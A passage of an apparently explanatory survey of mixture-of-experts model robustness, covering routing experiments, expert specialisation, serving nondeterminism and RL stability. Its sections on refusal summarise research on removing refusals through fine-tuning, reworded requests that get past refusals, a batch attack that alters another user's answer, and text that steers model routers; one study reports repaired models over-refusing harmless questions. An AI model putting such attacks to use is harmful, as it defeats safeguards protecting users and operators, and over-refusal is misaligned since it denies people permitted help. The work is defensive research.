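| MoLM-350M (MoE) | 90.4 | 81.2 | 94.4 | 89.4 |
| OpenLlama-3B | 93.1 | 83.3 | 96.8 | 90.8 |
| LlamaMoE-3B (MoE) | 92.4 | 83.7 | 96.6 | 91.1 |

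In every pair, the MoE was more accurate on both harder tests, and its accuracy fell by fewer points from the ordinary test. Its lead therefore grew on unfamiliar text, whereas in Artetxe and colleagues' comparison the MoE's lead shrank. Chen and colleagues interpret the wider lead as a sign that the MoEs' robustness doesn't come only from their larger total size.

That inference depends partly on measuring in points. Switch-base made 12% fewer errors than T5-base on SNLI and 11% fewer on SNLI-hard, so its lead in points grew only because T5-base made more errors on SNLI-hard. MoLM made 12% fewer errors than Pythia on SNLI and 16% fewer on SNLI-hard, but on the reviews the reduction fell from 26% on the originals to 18% on the altered versions. The paper also reports that MoLM's gain on the altered reviews was about 1.7 times its gain on the originals, but the scores give gains of 2.4 and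 2.0 points, a ratio of 1.2.

One comparison does favour Chen and colleagues' reading. Pythia-1.4B is more than three times the size of Pythia-410M but was only 0.8 points more accurate on SNLI-hard, while MoLM was 3.7 points more accurate than Pythia-410M. Within the Pythia family, greater size alone did not produce a gain as large as MoLM's. But Pythia and MoLM differ in more than size and sparsity; for example, MoLM has experts in its attention blocks too.

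LlamaMoE is the only MoE that was less accurate than its dense counterpart, OpenLlama-3B, on the ordinary tests but more accurate on the harder ones. This pair is the least suitable for comparing architectures. LlamaMoE's developers made it by dividing the parameters of LLaMA-2-7B, a dense model, into experts and then continuing the training, whereas OpenLlama-3B is a separate and smaller model. LlamaMoE may have inherited its robustness from the larger dense network. Switch-base and T5-base are the best-matched pair, since they share a basic design and pre-training data. Among the pairs in which the MoE did better on all four tests, they show the smallest differences.

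Chen and colleagues also used ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool strong language models. The MoEs scored 2.0 to 2.6 points higher than the dense models, but all the models had already been trained on ANLI examples, so the test measures performance on difficult questions of a familiar kind.

Fine-tuning settings could change the results by about as much as the choice of architecture did. Expert dropout switches off random parts of the experts during training. Raising it from 10% to 20% increased Switch-base's accuracy on sentence-inference datasets outside the training domain from 49.4% to 52.2%. A small load-balancing penalty raised MoLM's accuracy on such datasets from 45.2% to 47.3%, and its accuracy on familiar data by only 0.6 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that balancing helps because it makes each expert competent at more of the task. If so, balancing reduces the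 narrowness that the DEMix results showed to be a weakness.

The researchers also recorded MoLM's routes and found that changing the style of a review changed many of them, mostly in the middle layers. Stronger style changes altered the routing more. The researchers interpret this as the router adapting to the new style, but a router that was making more mistakes would also change its routes. Distinguishing between these explanations requires replacing the routes and measuring whether the answers improve.

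## Experiments that change the route inside a trained model

A trained MoE still contains the experts that its router didn't choose for a token, so researchers can freeze all the weights, run a different set of experts for that token, and measure how the prediction changes. If the new set has the same number of experts, the amount of computation stays the same, so any improvement comes from a better choice of experts. Teng and colleagues also force wrong routes to test a training method. These experiments can show how much a bad route worsens predictions and whether better routes exist than the ones the router chose, but they can't show which kind of model is more brittle, because a dense model has no routes to swap.

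### Thirty-two alternatives for each token

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, applied this design to four open language models. They had each model solve hard maths problems and kept the solutions that reached the correct answer. At each token of a solution, they replaced the route in one layer with each of 32 sampled alternatives. To sample a route, they took the 32 experts with the highest router scores, added random noise to each score and kept the top $k$. For example, if the last place would go to one of two experts with scores of 1.0 and 0.8, adding noise of 0.1 to the first score and 0.5 to the second would give the place to the second expert. Most alternatives therefore consist of experts with fairly high router scores.

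For each route, the researchers recomputed the experts' weights, ran the rest of the model as usual, and recorded the probability of the token that came next in the correct solution. They called a token "confident" if this probability averaged more than 90% over the 32 alternative routes, "fragile" if it averaged 50% or less, and "ambiguous" if it fell in between.

The table gives results for the final MoE layer, in percent. The last two columns show how often the router's own route ranked first, or in the top ten, among the 33 candidates.

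| Model and experts run | Token group | Share of tokens | Probability, router's route | Probability, best route | Ranked first | In top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 8 of 128 | Confident | 78.7 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 51.9 | 80.5 |
| | Fragile | 6.9 | 40.2 | 60.6 | 0.8 | 36.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, 4 of 32 | Confident | 71.8 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 13.9 | 65.9 |
| | Fragile | 12.8 | 26.2 | 38.1 | 1.8 | 44.8 |
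| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 6 of 64 plus 2 shared | Confident | 67.0 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 4.6 | 46.2 |
| | Fragile | 11.9 | 42.6 | 67.5 | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| OLMoE, 8 of 64 | Confident | 52.5 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 43.0 | 95.8 |
| | Fragile | 14.8 | 57.3 | 78.1 | 6.4 | 59.0 |

On fragile tokens, the best sampled route raised the probability of the correct continuation by 12 to 25 percentage points. For Qwen3, the gain was 11.4 points in an early layer, 12.8 in a middle layer and 20.4 in the last. The gain was between 19 and 21 points on two maths competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. Yoon and colleagues conclude that routers choose well on confident tokens but miss better routes on uncertain ones. They note that confident tokens are an easy test, since almost any sampled route gets them right.

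### How much of the gap is hindsight?

The researchers picked the best route after seeing which token came next, but a router has to choose before seeing it. Suppose the next token's probabilities under the 32 alternative routes vary randomly around its probability under the router's own route, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the 32 would then be about 21 points above the router's on average, roughly Qwen3's gap, even if a router had no way to predict which route would be best.

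The Qwen3 rankings are consistent with this. If the order were random, the router's route would rank first 3% of the time and in the top ten 30% of the time. On fragile tokens, it ranked first less often than that but in the top ten more often, as expected for a route near the middle of the scatter. The fact that it very rarely ranked first is therefore not evidence that the router tends to select bad routes.

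A fragile token may also be a point where several continuations would work. If the recorded solution continues with "so" where "therefore" would have worked equally well, the best route may just be the one that favours "so". Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement where the recorded token was a lucky choice.

The results also give some idea of how much harm a wrong route does. In Qwen3, the router's own route gave the correct continuation about the same probability as the alternatives did on average, at every level of difficulty. Running other plausible experts in one layer therefore did little harm on average, which counts against the claim that misrouting a token causes a large error. OLMoE seems to depend more on its router. On its ambiguous tokens, the router's route gave the correct continuation a probability of 95.3%, while the alternatives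 averaged at most 90% by definition. On its fragile tokens, the figures were 57.3% and at most 50%. Some of this difference between the models could arise because the same amount of noise produces more distant alternatives in a model whose router scores are close together.

Tian and colleagues tested which experts in a route matter most by replacing either the top-ranked expert or all the other selected experts together. Replacing the top-ranked expert did more damage in seven of nine layers across OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE, and both exceptions were in OLMoE. In OLMoE's last layer, adding the second-ranked expert to the first raised the probability of the correct token by about 9% in relative terms, while adding the eighth raised it by 0.3%. A small change in the input will usually swap the lowest-ranked selected expert, because that expert is closest to the routing boundary. Most such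 swaps should therefore do little damage, which may partly explain why attacks on V-MoE changed many routes with little extra loss of accuracy.

These tests don't show what happens when a router goes badly wrong, or slightly wrong in every layer at once, because Yoon and colleagues changed one layer at a time and drew their alternatives from high-scoring experts. They also used text that the model had written itself. The fragile tokens in that text are difficult, but they aren't the unfamiliar or hostile inputs that the brittleness hypothesis concerns.

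### What training tells the router

Yoon and colleagues trace the missed routes to the way MoEs learn. Let $C$ be the loss on the next token and $h$ the layer's output. If the softmax covers only the selected experts, the training signal for expert $j$'s score is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial r_j} = \begin{cases} w_j\,\nabla_h C \cdot \big(E_j(x) - h\big) & \text{if } j \text{ is selected,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

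Training raises a selected expert's score if shifting the output towards that expert would lower the loss. An unselected expert produces no output, so the loss doesn't reflect whether it would have done better. In OLMoE, the softmax covers all the experts, so training also adjusts the scores of unselected experts, but the adjustment doesn't depend on what those experts would have computed.

Load balancing may lead the model to try an underused expert more often, but it doesn't identify which tokens would benefit from that expert. Its signal depends only on the router's scores and on how many tokens each expert receives.

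The argument shows how a poor route could survive training, but not that this is the main reason for the gaps. A router uses the same weights for every token, so it can learn about an expert from similar tokens that were sent to it. A direct test would train a model with a loss that also scores some alternative routes and check whether the gaps shrink. Yoon and colleagues propose this test but haven't run it.

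They did retrain the final-layer router in Qwen3 and GPT-OSS to favour the sampled routes that worked better on hard tokens, leaving everything else frozen. This changed less than 0.001% of the parameters. They then tested the models on 90 competition problems, with 160 attempts at each, and measured the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts would be correct. The retrained models did slightly better than the originals at most values of $K$, and the 95% confidence bands didn't overlap over part of the range. Those bands account for random variation between attempts at the same problems, but not for the choice of problems.

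Retraining the router captured well under a tenth of the apparent gain from choosing the best sampled route in hindsight. On the same solutions, the retrained router's route ranked first on 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%, but the gap to the best route grew from 19.2 to 21.9 points. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the average probability over all tokens rose from 89.6% to 89.8% after retraining. Always taking the best sampled route would have given about 93.6%. A more flexible router, or changes to several layers, might recover more.

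### How specialised are trained experts?

The harm from a wrong route depends on how much the experts differ. In 2024, Muennighoff and colleagues described OLMoE's experts as specialists in subjects and vocabulary, while other researchers found that routing followed individual words and syntax. More recent studies that looked inside the experts found mixed evidence.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks. For each expert in 14 layers of three models, they gave a language model 20 passages in which that expert contributed most and asked it to describe the expert in one sentence. They then tested whether the description could be used to distinguish new passages where the expert was active from passages where other experts were. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One OLMoE expert handles the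 endings of chemical names, another patents and legal citations, and a third closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

Herbst and colleagues also sorted the vocabulary into groups, varying the number from 10 to 5,000, and measured how far each expert's output departed from the average for its layer. In OLMoE's late layers, the experts looked much more specialised with 5,000 groups than with 10, which they interpret as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. Some of this difference is automatic, because differences between two distributions tend to grow when the categories get finer.

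*RouterInterp* (2026), by contrast, identifies the 20 features of the model's internal activations that best predict when an expert will run, and finds that they usually belong to many unrelated topics. This is compatible with the earlier finding if an expert contributes most strongly to one kind of token but also runs on many others. The wider range of tokens probably matters more for misrouting, because the expert was trained on all of them.

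Human categories may also be the wrong ones to use when looking for specialisation among experts. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that a router responds to distances between the model's internal representations, which may not match how far apart the subjects seem to a person. Specialisation by language also varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports a measurable preference for either Hebrew or English in 56.2% of a Qwen model's experts, but in only about a quarter of a Nemotron model's.

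Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, report that the same few experts dominate regardless of subject. They ran OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MMLU questions in nine subject areas. In each layer, they identified a "standing committee" of experts that ranked near the top in almost every area. In the layers they list, committees of two to five experts received between 30% and 70% of the total routing weight.

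This probably overstates the overlap, because by default Wang and colleagues recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice questions on different subjects often end in much the same way, which may be why their last tokens reach the same experts. OLMoE's developers also trained it to spread tokens evenly across experts, so routing is unlikely to be this concentrated at every position.

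When the researchers blocked the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12% in the three layers they highlight. The share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to more than a third. The model did worse than chance even on the questions it answered, so the intervention may have disrupted its output more generally. The researchers didn't compare these results with blocking experts outside the committee that were used equally often, or random experts. The experiment therefore shows that the model depends on some experts, but not that it depends on them because they belong to the committee.

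Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, help reconcile these accounts by examining individual neurons, the small units inside each expert. They scored each neuron by its contribution to the layer's output, including the router's weight for its expert, and selected the top 6.25% for each kind of text. Across six models, two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of these neurons. Samples of different kinds, such as medicine and code, shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% for randomly selected neurons.

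Neurons important to only one kind of text are concentrated in certain experts. For a typical kind, 13% to 23% of a layer's experts held 66% to 83% of these neurons. These experts also received a larger share of the routing for that kind of text than for others, by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model. Each expert therefore handles several kinds of text but is used more for some than for others. Part of the pattern reflects the form of the task, since multiple-choice and free-form text on the same subject shared only about 35% of their top neurons.

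### What overlap implies for a wrong route

The neuron measurements are further evidence that routing text to the wrong expert does less harm in an ordinary MoE than in DEMix, where each expert trained on a single source. An expert that mainly handles code has probably processed some medical text as well, though it has fewer of the neurons needed for medical text.

Overlap between experts therefore weakens the brittleness hypothesis without refuting it. When a small change in the input alters the route, the router usually picks a close alternative to the original expert, and the replacement tests on Qwen3 suggest that overlap makes this substitution fairly harmless. A larger shift in the data could send tokens to experts that behave quite differently. If the model relies mainly on a few experts for every subject, they act somewhat like shared experts and limit the damage as long as the router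 keeps selecting them, but the damage could be severe if the shift causes the router to drop them.

Average overlap is also weak evidence about rarely used abilities, because a model can tolerate wrong routes on most text and still depend on a few experts for one particular behaviour.

### Refusal and the repair of refusal

Several studies have found that an MoE's refusal of harmful requests can depend heavily on a small share of its experts, so a change in routing can weaken that refusal. Researchers trying to protect refusal have shown how this can happen by accident and how far training can correct it.

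Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, studied what happens when someone fine-tunes a model that already refuses harmful requests. As fine-tuning went on, the routing of harmful requests in three MoEs moved steadily further from what it had been before, and the models gave more unsafe answers. This happened even with harmless training data, and the effect was larger when the data included harmful examples. This correlation alone doesn't show that one change caused the other.

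Their defence, SafeMoE, gives better evidence. It periodically shows the model 100 harmful requests during fine-tuning and penalises any difference between its routing weights and those of the original model:

$$L_{\text{routing}} = \text{average of } D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{original weights} \,\|\, \text{current weights}\big).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of weights are identical and grows as they become more different. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE to summarise dialogues on data that included harmful examples, it gave unsafe answers to 62% of harmful test requests. SafeMoE reduced this to 5%, while the summarisation score fell from 49.3 to 48.9 and training took about 2% longer. On a second task, writing database queries, 17% of OLMoE's answers to harmful requests remained unsafe.

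In five larger models, SafeMoE reduced the share of unsafe answers from 67–84% to 2–8%. Four of these models stayed within two percentage points of their original accuracy on a general knowledge exam. The fifth, GPT-OSS-20B, dropped from 85.4% to 79.6%, but fine-tuning without the defence lowered it further, to 77.5%.

SafeMoE works, but it may not work through routing alone. Its penalty also trains the parts of the network that feed the routers, so it may preserve how the model internally represents a harmful request as well as how it routes one. In that case, the defence would resemble methods that could also protect a dense model.

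In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) address requests reworded to get past a model's refusals. Ordinary safety training can appear to solve this problem, but the researchers suspected that the model was learning to send such requests around the experts responsible for the unsafe answers, without correcting those experts.

When the original routes were put back into OLMoE after ordinary safety training, the share of harmless responses fell from at least 99% to between 54% and 61%, depending on the type of rewording. Much of the improvement in safety therefore depended on the new routes. The test is somewhat harsh, because ordinary training adapts the experts and routers to each other, and restoring only the old routes breaks that match.

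Their repair, RASA, holds the routes fixed while it retrains the experts that run more often when a reworded request succeeds. It then trains the routers to route the reworded request like the plain version, which the model refuses. The experts RASA retrains differ from the ones SafeMoE tries to keep active, although both papers call them "safety-critical". With the original routes restored, a RASA-repaired model still gave harmless responses 94% to 96% of the time. This is partly by design, since RASA trains the experts under fixed routes.

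A comparison with random experts is more convincing. When Liang and colleagues undid the repair in the selected experts, the share of harmless responses fell from 100% to 31%. Undoing it in the same number of random experts lowered the share only to 92%. The selected experts made up 10% to 15% of each layer, so the behaviour was concentrated but depended on more than one or two experts.

RASA raised the share of harmless responses to between 98% and 100% in OLMoE and Qwen3 when its training covered all three types of rewording in the test. But when Qwen3 was trained on only one type, it gave harmless responses to between 0% and 50% of requests reworded in the other two ways. Attacks that adapted over several turns of conversation were harder still to defend against, and about half of them succeeded even against an extended version of RASA.

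General ability changed little on most benchmarks, but the repaired models more often refused harmless questions that sounded sensitive. The refusal rate rose from 5% to 24% in Qwen3 and from 17% to 24% in OLMoE. Ordinary safety training produced much higher rates, between 50% and 97%.

### What an outsider can reach

Exploiting these weaknesses requires different kinds of access. Only someone who has the weights or controls the software that runs the model can choose its experts directly. Someone with that access could also fine-tune the refusals out of a dense model, though refusals may be easier to remove when they are concentrated in a few experts. Causing the routing drift that SafeMoE prevents requires fine-tuning the model, which anyone can do with published weights. Some companies also offer fine-tuning as a service without releasing their weights, so they can apply a defence.

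Reworded requests require only the ability to send text, so they are the most relevant to a model that people can use only through a website or an application. They also get past the refusals of dense models. Liang and colleagues show that routing affects how an MoE fails and how well a repair holds, but they tested no dense models, so they can't establish that MoEs are easier to fool through input alone. They also tested RASA against an attack designed to avoid the repaired experts, with full access to the weights. The attack succeeded 12% of the time after RASA, 60% after ordinary safety training, and 85% on the original OLMoE. That was one attack on one model, and other attacks with the same access might do better.

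## Studies of serving systems: shared batches, rounding and model selection

In the experiments so far, a token's route depended only on the model and the text. A service with many users processes several of their requests together as one batch, and its hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Either can change a route even when the user's text stays the same. Some services also put a router in front of several complete models, so one wrong choice affects the whole answer.

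### Tokens displaced by other users

Apart from rounding, a dense model's answer to one request doesn't depend on the other requests in the batch. In an MoE with capacity limits it can, because a full expert skips any further tokens, whichever request they come from. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, tested whether someone could use this to change another user's answer. They used Mixtral-8×7B, an open language model that runs two of eight experts per token. Mixtral has no capacity limit by default, so they added one and assigned places to tokens in batch order.

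The batch held eight prompts of 12 tokens each, and each expert could process 38 of the 96 tokens, about 1.6 times an even share. The last prompt asked for the sum of 1 and 1. The researchers controlled the other seven and searched for versions that made the correct answer to the last prompt less likely. Eventually the seven prompts filled one expert, which skipped the only token the last prompt had sent to it. The model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1.

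This was an easy target, since the model had given "2" a probability of only 25.9% and "1" about 20%. The attacker also had to see the output probabilities, control the rest of the batch and place the victim last; the attack failed when the victim came first. The same seven prompts caused an error in one of two similar sums. Hayes and colleagues call this a toy setting and say it is unclear whether such attacks threaten deployed models.

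Removing the capacity limit prevents the attack completely. The attack also failed when each expert had room for at least twice an even share of the tokens, when the batch order was random, and when the router sampled its experts instead of always taking the top two. Hayes and colleagues present these three measures as making the attack harder, but do not guarantee that they prevent it.

Mixtral's default software and OLMoE avoid the problem by dropping no tokens, and He, Cai and colleagues (2025) write in *Capacity-Aware Inference* that deployed MoEs often do the same. A year earlier, Hayes and colleagues wrote that many MoEs are deployed with capacity limits and first-come routing. Whether a particular service is exposed therefore depends on its software.

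Running without limits is slow when the load is uneven, because the other experts have to wait for the busiest ones to finish. In OLMoE, He and colleagues found that the busiest experts received more than seven times the average number of tokens. They propose bringing limits back with a better rule for which tokens to skip. With a limit of 1.5 times the average load, skipping the tokens that arrived last lowered the average score on eight benchmarks from 64.0 to 55.1, while skipping those with the lowest router scores lowered it only to 63.1. For OLMoE, they report that the MoE layers ran 30% faster, with a 0.9% drop in performance.

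The score-based rule ignores batch order, so Hayes and colleagues' attacker would no longer gain an advantage by placing the victim last. But other users' tokens can still displace a token if they score higher, so some dependence between users remains.

In another design, expert-choice routing, each expert picks its preferred tokens from the batch, so a token's route depends on the other tokens even without an attacker. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) replaces this competition between tokens with thresholds based on the whole token population. It reports specialisation similar to that of expert choice over large batches, without the dependence on batch size.

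### From the order of addition to a different word

Computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. With four significant digits, $(1000 + 0.4) + 0.4$ gives 1000, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, but $1000 + (0.4 + 0.4)$ gives 1001. Such differences are usually harmless, but in a top-k layer they can swap two experts whose scores are nearly equal.

Zhu (2026), in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, studied DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model that runs six routed experts and one shared expert per token. A layer can add the six routed experts' weighted outputs in 720 orders. Zhu varied the order and precision of this sum and compared the results with those of the unmodified software.

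In one trace, the prompt was "why the sheep". The altered sum changed the numbers in the third layer's output by at most 0.04, which slightly changed the expert scores in the next layer's router. The sixth- and seventh-ranked experts had been only 0.003 apart, so this change replaced one selected expert with another. The first four generated tokens stayed the same, but the fifth changed, turning "are not in the fold" into "are not in the pen".

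The difference persisted through those four identical tokens because the attention blocks store numbers from earlier tokens and reuse them for later ones. To confirm this in a related case, Zhu replaced the stored numbers in a normal run with those from an altered run. The normal run then produced the altered run's continuation and matched its routes at every recorded step. Two runs can therefore look the same to a user for several words while differing internally.

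Zhu also ran 192 trials for each of four kinds of arithmetic, using three prompts and a random order of addition in every layer. The table shows how many trials differed from the unmodified software over eight generated tokens.

| Precision of experts' outputs | Precision of running sum | Trials with a changed route | Trials with changed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 32-bit | 192 | 161 |
| 16-bit | 32-bit | 0 | 0 |
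| 32-bit | 16-bit | 192 | 178 |
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 192 | 172 |

A changed route does not always change the answer. In the three rows where every trial changed its route, between 14 and 31 trials still produced the same eight tokens. The second row matches the software's normal arithmetic, and the order of addition made no difference there. The greater precision in the first row did not help because it changed the numbers passed to the rest of the model.

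When the text did change, its meaning could reverse. For a Chinese prompt that begins "A friend called yesterday", some orders produced a story about a company hiring staff and others produced one about layoffs.

Zhu stresses that these experiments show such changes are possible but don't measure how often real hardware causes them. The experiments also don't establish that the route was responsible, because the altered sum changes the numbers passed to every later part of the network, and Zhu didn't repeat the trials with the routes held fixed.

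### Dense models drift too

Rounding can also change a dense model's text when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports a test of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small dense model. Processing a text in a batch of 32 instead of alone changed the most likely next token at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), and the top two candidates had been nearly tied in every case. There were no changes when the text was processed alone twice.

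One changed token can alter everything after it, so even a low rate of token changes adds up over a long answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, replaced the code that computes attention with a mathematically equivalent version, and three dense models then gave different text on 39% to 55% of maths prompts. The one model with a usable accuracy comparison scored 90.2% and 92.6% with the two versions, so most of the changed text still led to an equally good answer.

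Verma also compared dense models with MoEs by running one prompt in five batch settings. Over repeated tests, one dense Qwen model produced one distinct answer and another produced two. A Qwen MoE also produced two, and GPT-OSS-20B, another MoE, produced 3.8 on average. An earlier run had shown a wider gap between the Qwen models, but the repeated tests did not reproduce it. This is weak evidence that MoEs are more sensitive, because the comparison used only one prompt and unmatched models, and did not record the routes.

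Xin (2026) made a better-matched comparison in *MoE Pretraining*, by training small language models on the same data from the same random starting weights. The runs divided the work among processors differently, which changes the order in which numbers are added. The main MoE had about 25 million parameters, 10 million of them active, and the dense model had the same active size. Xin measured how far two models' predictions diverged, as a fraction of the divergence caused by new random starting weights.

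With 32-bit arithmetic, the fraction was 0.80 for the MoE and 0.12 for the dense model. With 16-bit arithmetic, it rose to 0.58 for the dense model and stayed at about 0.8 for the MoE. Early in training, almost all the routes that changed were ones where two experts had nearly tied. Other routes changed too as the weights began to differ. Dividing the same parameters among 64 experts instead of 8 raised the share of near-ties from 2.7% to 23.3%, but the predictions drifted no further.

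These results support the claim that top-k routing amplifies tiny disturbances. The divergent MoEs had about the same error on held-out text, so the results don't show a loss of quality. The divergence makes work harder for developers who need to reproduce a model exactly, for instance to find the cause of a fault. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a way to avoid the problem when running a trained model. Integer sums have no rounding error, so the same weights and input always give the same route.

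### Different routes in generation and training

Reinforcement learning can turn small differences in routing into a failure of training. When developers use it to teach maths, the model writes solutions, a checker marks them, and training makes the tokens of correct solutions more likely. Developers often use one program to generate the solutions and another to train on them. For each token $y_t$, the update depends on the ratio

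$$w_t = \frac{\pi(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)},$$

where $\mu$ is the probability in the generation program and $\pi$ the probability in the training program. Before any update the weights are identical, so the ratio should be 1. If the programs route the token differently, it can be far from 1, and training may adjust experts that played no part in writing the solution.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, compared Qwen3-30B-A3B's routing in the training and inference programs on 2,048 maths problems. About 10% of routing decisions differed. Since each token passes through dozens of routers, 94% of tokens reached a different expert in at least one layer.

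The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two programs' output probabilities was 0.0015 for this MoE and 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model. To find out how much of the gap came from routing, Ma and colleagues recorded the experts used in generation and forced the training program to use the same ones. The training program still used its own scores to compute how much weight each expert's output received.

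The divergence fell to 0.00075, closing almost nine-tenths of the gap to the dense model. Tokens with very different probabilities in the two programs became about ten times rarer. The models differ in size and training, so the dense figure is only a rough reference point. But the replay changes only the choice of experts in the same MoE, so the drop is good evidence that changed routes caused most of the extra mismatch.

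Ma and colleagues then trained with and without the replay, using GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The table shows each run's best score, in percent.

| Model and task | Best score without replay | Step at which training collapsed | Best score with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, instruction-tuned, maths | 62.23 | 60 | 71.83 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, base version, maths | 61.69 | 105 | 70.73 |
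| Qwen3-30B-A3B, software repair | 31.80 | 90 | 38.60 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, maths | 23.55 | 100 | 26.43 |

None of the runs with replay collapsed, and replay added only about 3% to the training time. In the instruction-tuned run without replay, more than a tenth of tokens had probabilities that differed by over a factor of two after step 60. The higher scores partly reflect longer training, since a collapsed run stops improving. GSPO, an algorithm that computes the correction over whole answers instead of single tokens, also stayed stable without replay. None of these runs used a dense model, so they don't show how often one would have collapsed under the same conditions.

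*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) warns that replay can bias training. *PR2* (2026) explains one way this could happen when the replayed routes come from an older version of the model. As the router changes, it may score other experts higher, but the replayed route keeps training from reaching them.

Comparing output probabilities can miss a routing mismatch. *Router Drift Control* (2026) gives the example of two experts that produce the same output for a token. Swapping them leaves every probability unchanged, but training then adjusts the wrong expert. Zhu's warning that a changed route need not change the answer applies here too, but the harm may appear only after further training.

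### Choosing between whole models

Some services use a router to choose one of several complete models for each query. *RerouteGuard* (2026) describes a common version in which the router chooses between a cheap model and a stronger, more expensive one. The router estimates the probability that the strong model would give the better answer, and uses that model if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold sends more queries to the cheap model, which saves money.

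An MoE layer usually blends several experts' outputs, and later layers can compensate for a poor one. A model router, by contrast, typically decides once, and the chosen model writes the entire answer. But each candidate is a complete model with broad training, so the harm from a wrong choice is limited to the gap between the models on that query. If the strong model answers 90% of certain queries correctly and the cheap one 70%, misrouting a tenth of them to the cheap one lowers accuracy by two points. An operator can also see which model answered and try another, which is much harder to do for every token and layer of an MoE.

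Such a router can lose its benefit on unfamiliar queries. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, tested routers on two collections of recorded answers, RouterBench with 11 models and SPROUT with 13. They left one type of task at a time out of the router's training, then tested the router on that type. They scored it by answer quality minus a penalty for cost, averaged over several penalties.

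| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Router using 100 queries with similar meaning | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Router using 100 queries with similar internal activations | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |

The router in the second row looks up the 100 most similar training queries and picks the model that did best on them. On new types of task, it did no better than a fixed choice of model that ignores the query. Torti and colleagues trace this to misleading neighbours, as about 80% of the 100 came from a single familiar task that resembled the new one in topic or format but often required a different model. The router in the third row applies the same rule but measures similarity with the internal activations of a language model that has read the query, and it beat the fixed choice on both collections. The failure therefore came from how the router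 represented queries, and routing between models can still work on unfamiliar tasks.

Milder shifts do less harm. *LLM Router* (2026) reports that six routers trained only on one exam's science and technology questions were 0.4 to 5.7 percentage points less accurate on its humanities and social science questions than the same routers trained on a full mixture. The router that was most accurate after full training, at 91.3%, had the largest drop.

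Routers may also choose a model based more on a query's subject than on its difficulty. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested three research routers and two commercial ones. One of the five sent every coding and maths query to the strongest model, even when a simpler model would have been enough. It sent attempts to get around a model's safety training to weaker models, which raised the risk of a harmful answer.

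People can also steer a router on purpose. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) found in *Rerouting LLM Routers* that adding certain text to a query could make routers choose the strong model, whatever the query was about. This worked against open and commercial routers, with or without access to their inner workings, and did not make the answers worse. The attack mainly harms the operator, who pays for the expensive model. Filtering out text with unusually high perplexity was not an effective defence, because attackers could make the added text look ordinary.

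Such errors could last if a service retrains its router on its own records. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that a router that keeps sending one type of query to an unsuitable model collects few examples of another model doing better, so retraining can reinforce the mistake. Someone might cause this deliberately by submitting many chosen queries. The paper raises this risk but doesn't measure it. The mechanism resembles the one Yoon and colleagues described for unselected experts inside MoEs. When the router chooses between whole models, an operator can break the loop fairly simply by sending a sample of queries to more than one model and comparing the answers.

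## Adversarial training of routers and experts

An MoE makes too many routing choices for an operator to check them one by one, but developers can train it on inputs altered to mislead it, a method known as adversarial training. It puts an attack inside the usual search for good weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \operatorname*{average}_{(x,y)}\ \Big[\max_{\|z\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell(f_\theta(x+z),\,y)\Big].$$

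$\theta$ stands for all the model's weights. For each batch, the developer attacks the current model, usually with PGD, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. With a ten-step attack, each update requires eleven gradient computations instead of one. A common variant, TRADES, trains on the clean images and adds a penalty when the predictions for an image and its altered copy differ.

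An attack on an MoE can also change which weights get trained, whereas in a dense network every altered image trains all the weights. If the router sends a clean photograph to expert A and its altered copy to expert B, only B learns from the attack. If a later update makes the router send such copies to A, they reach an expert that has never trained on them.

### Where ordinary adversarial training fell short

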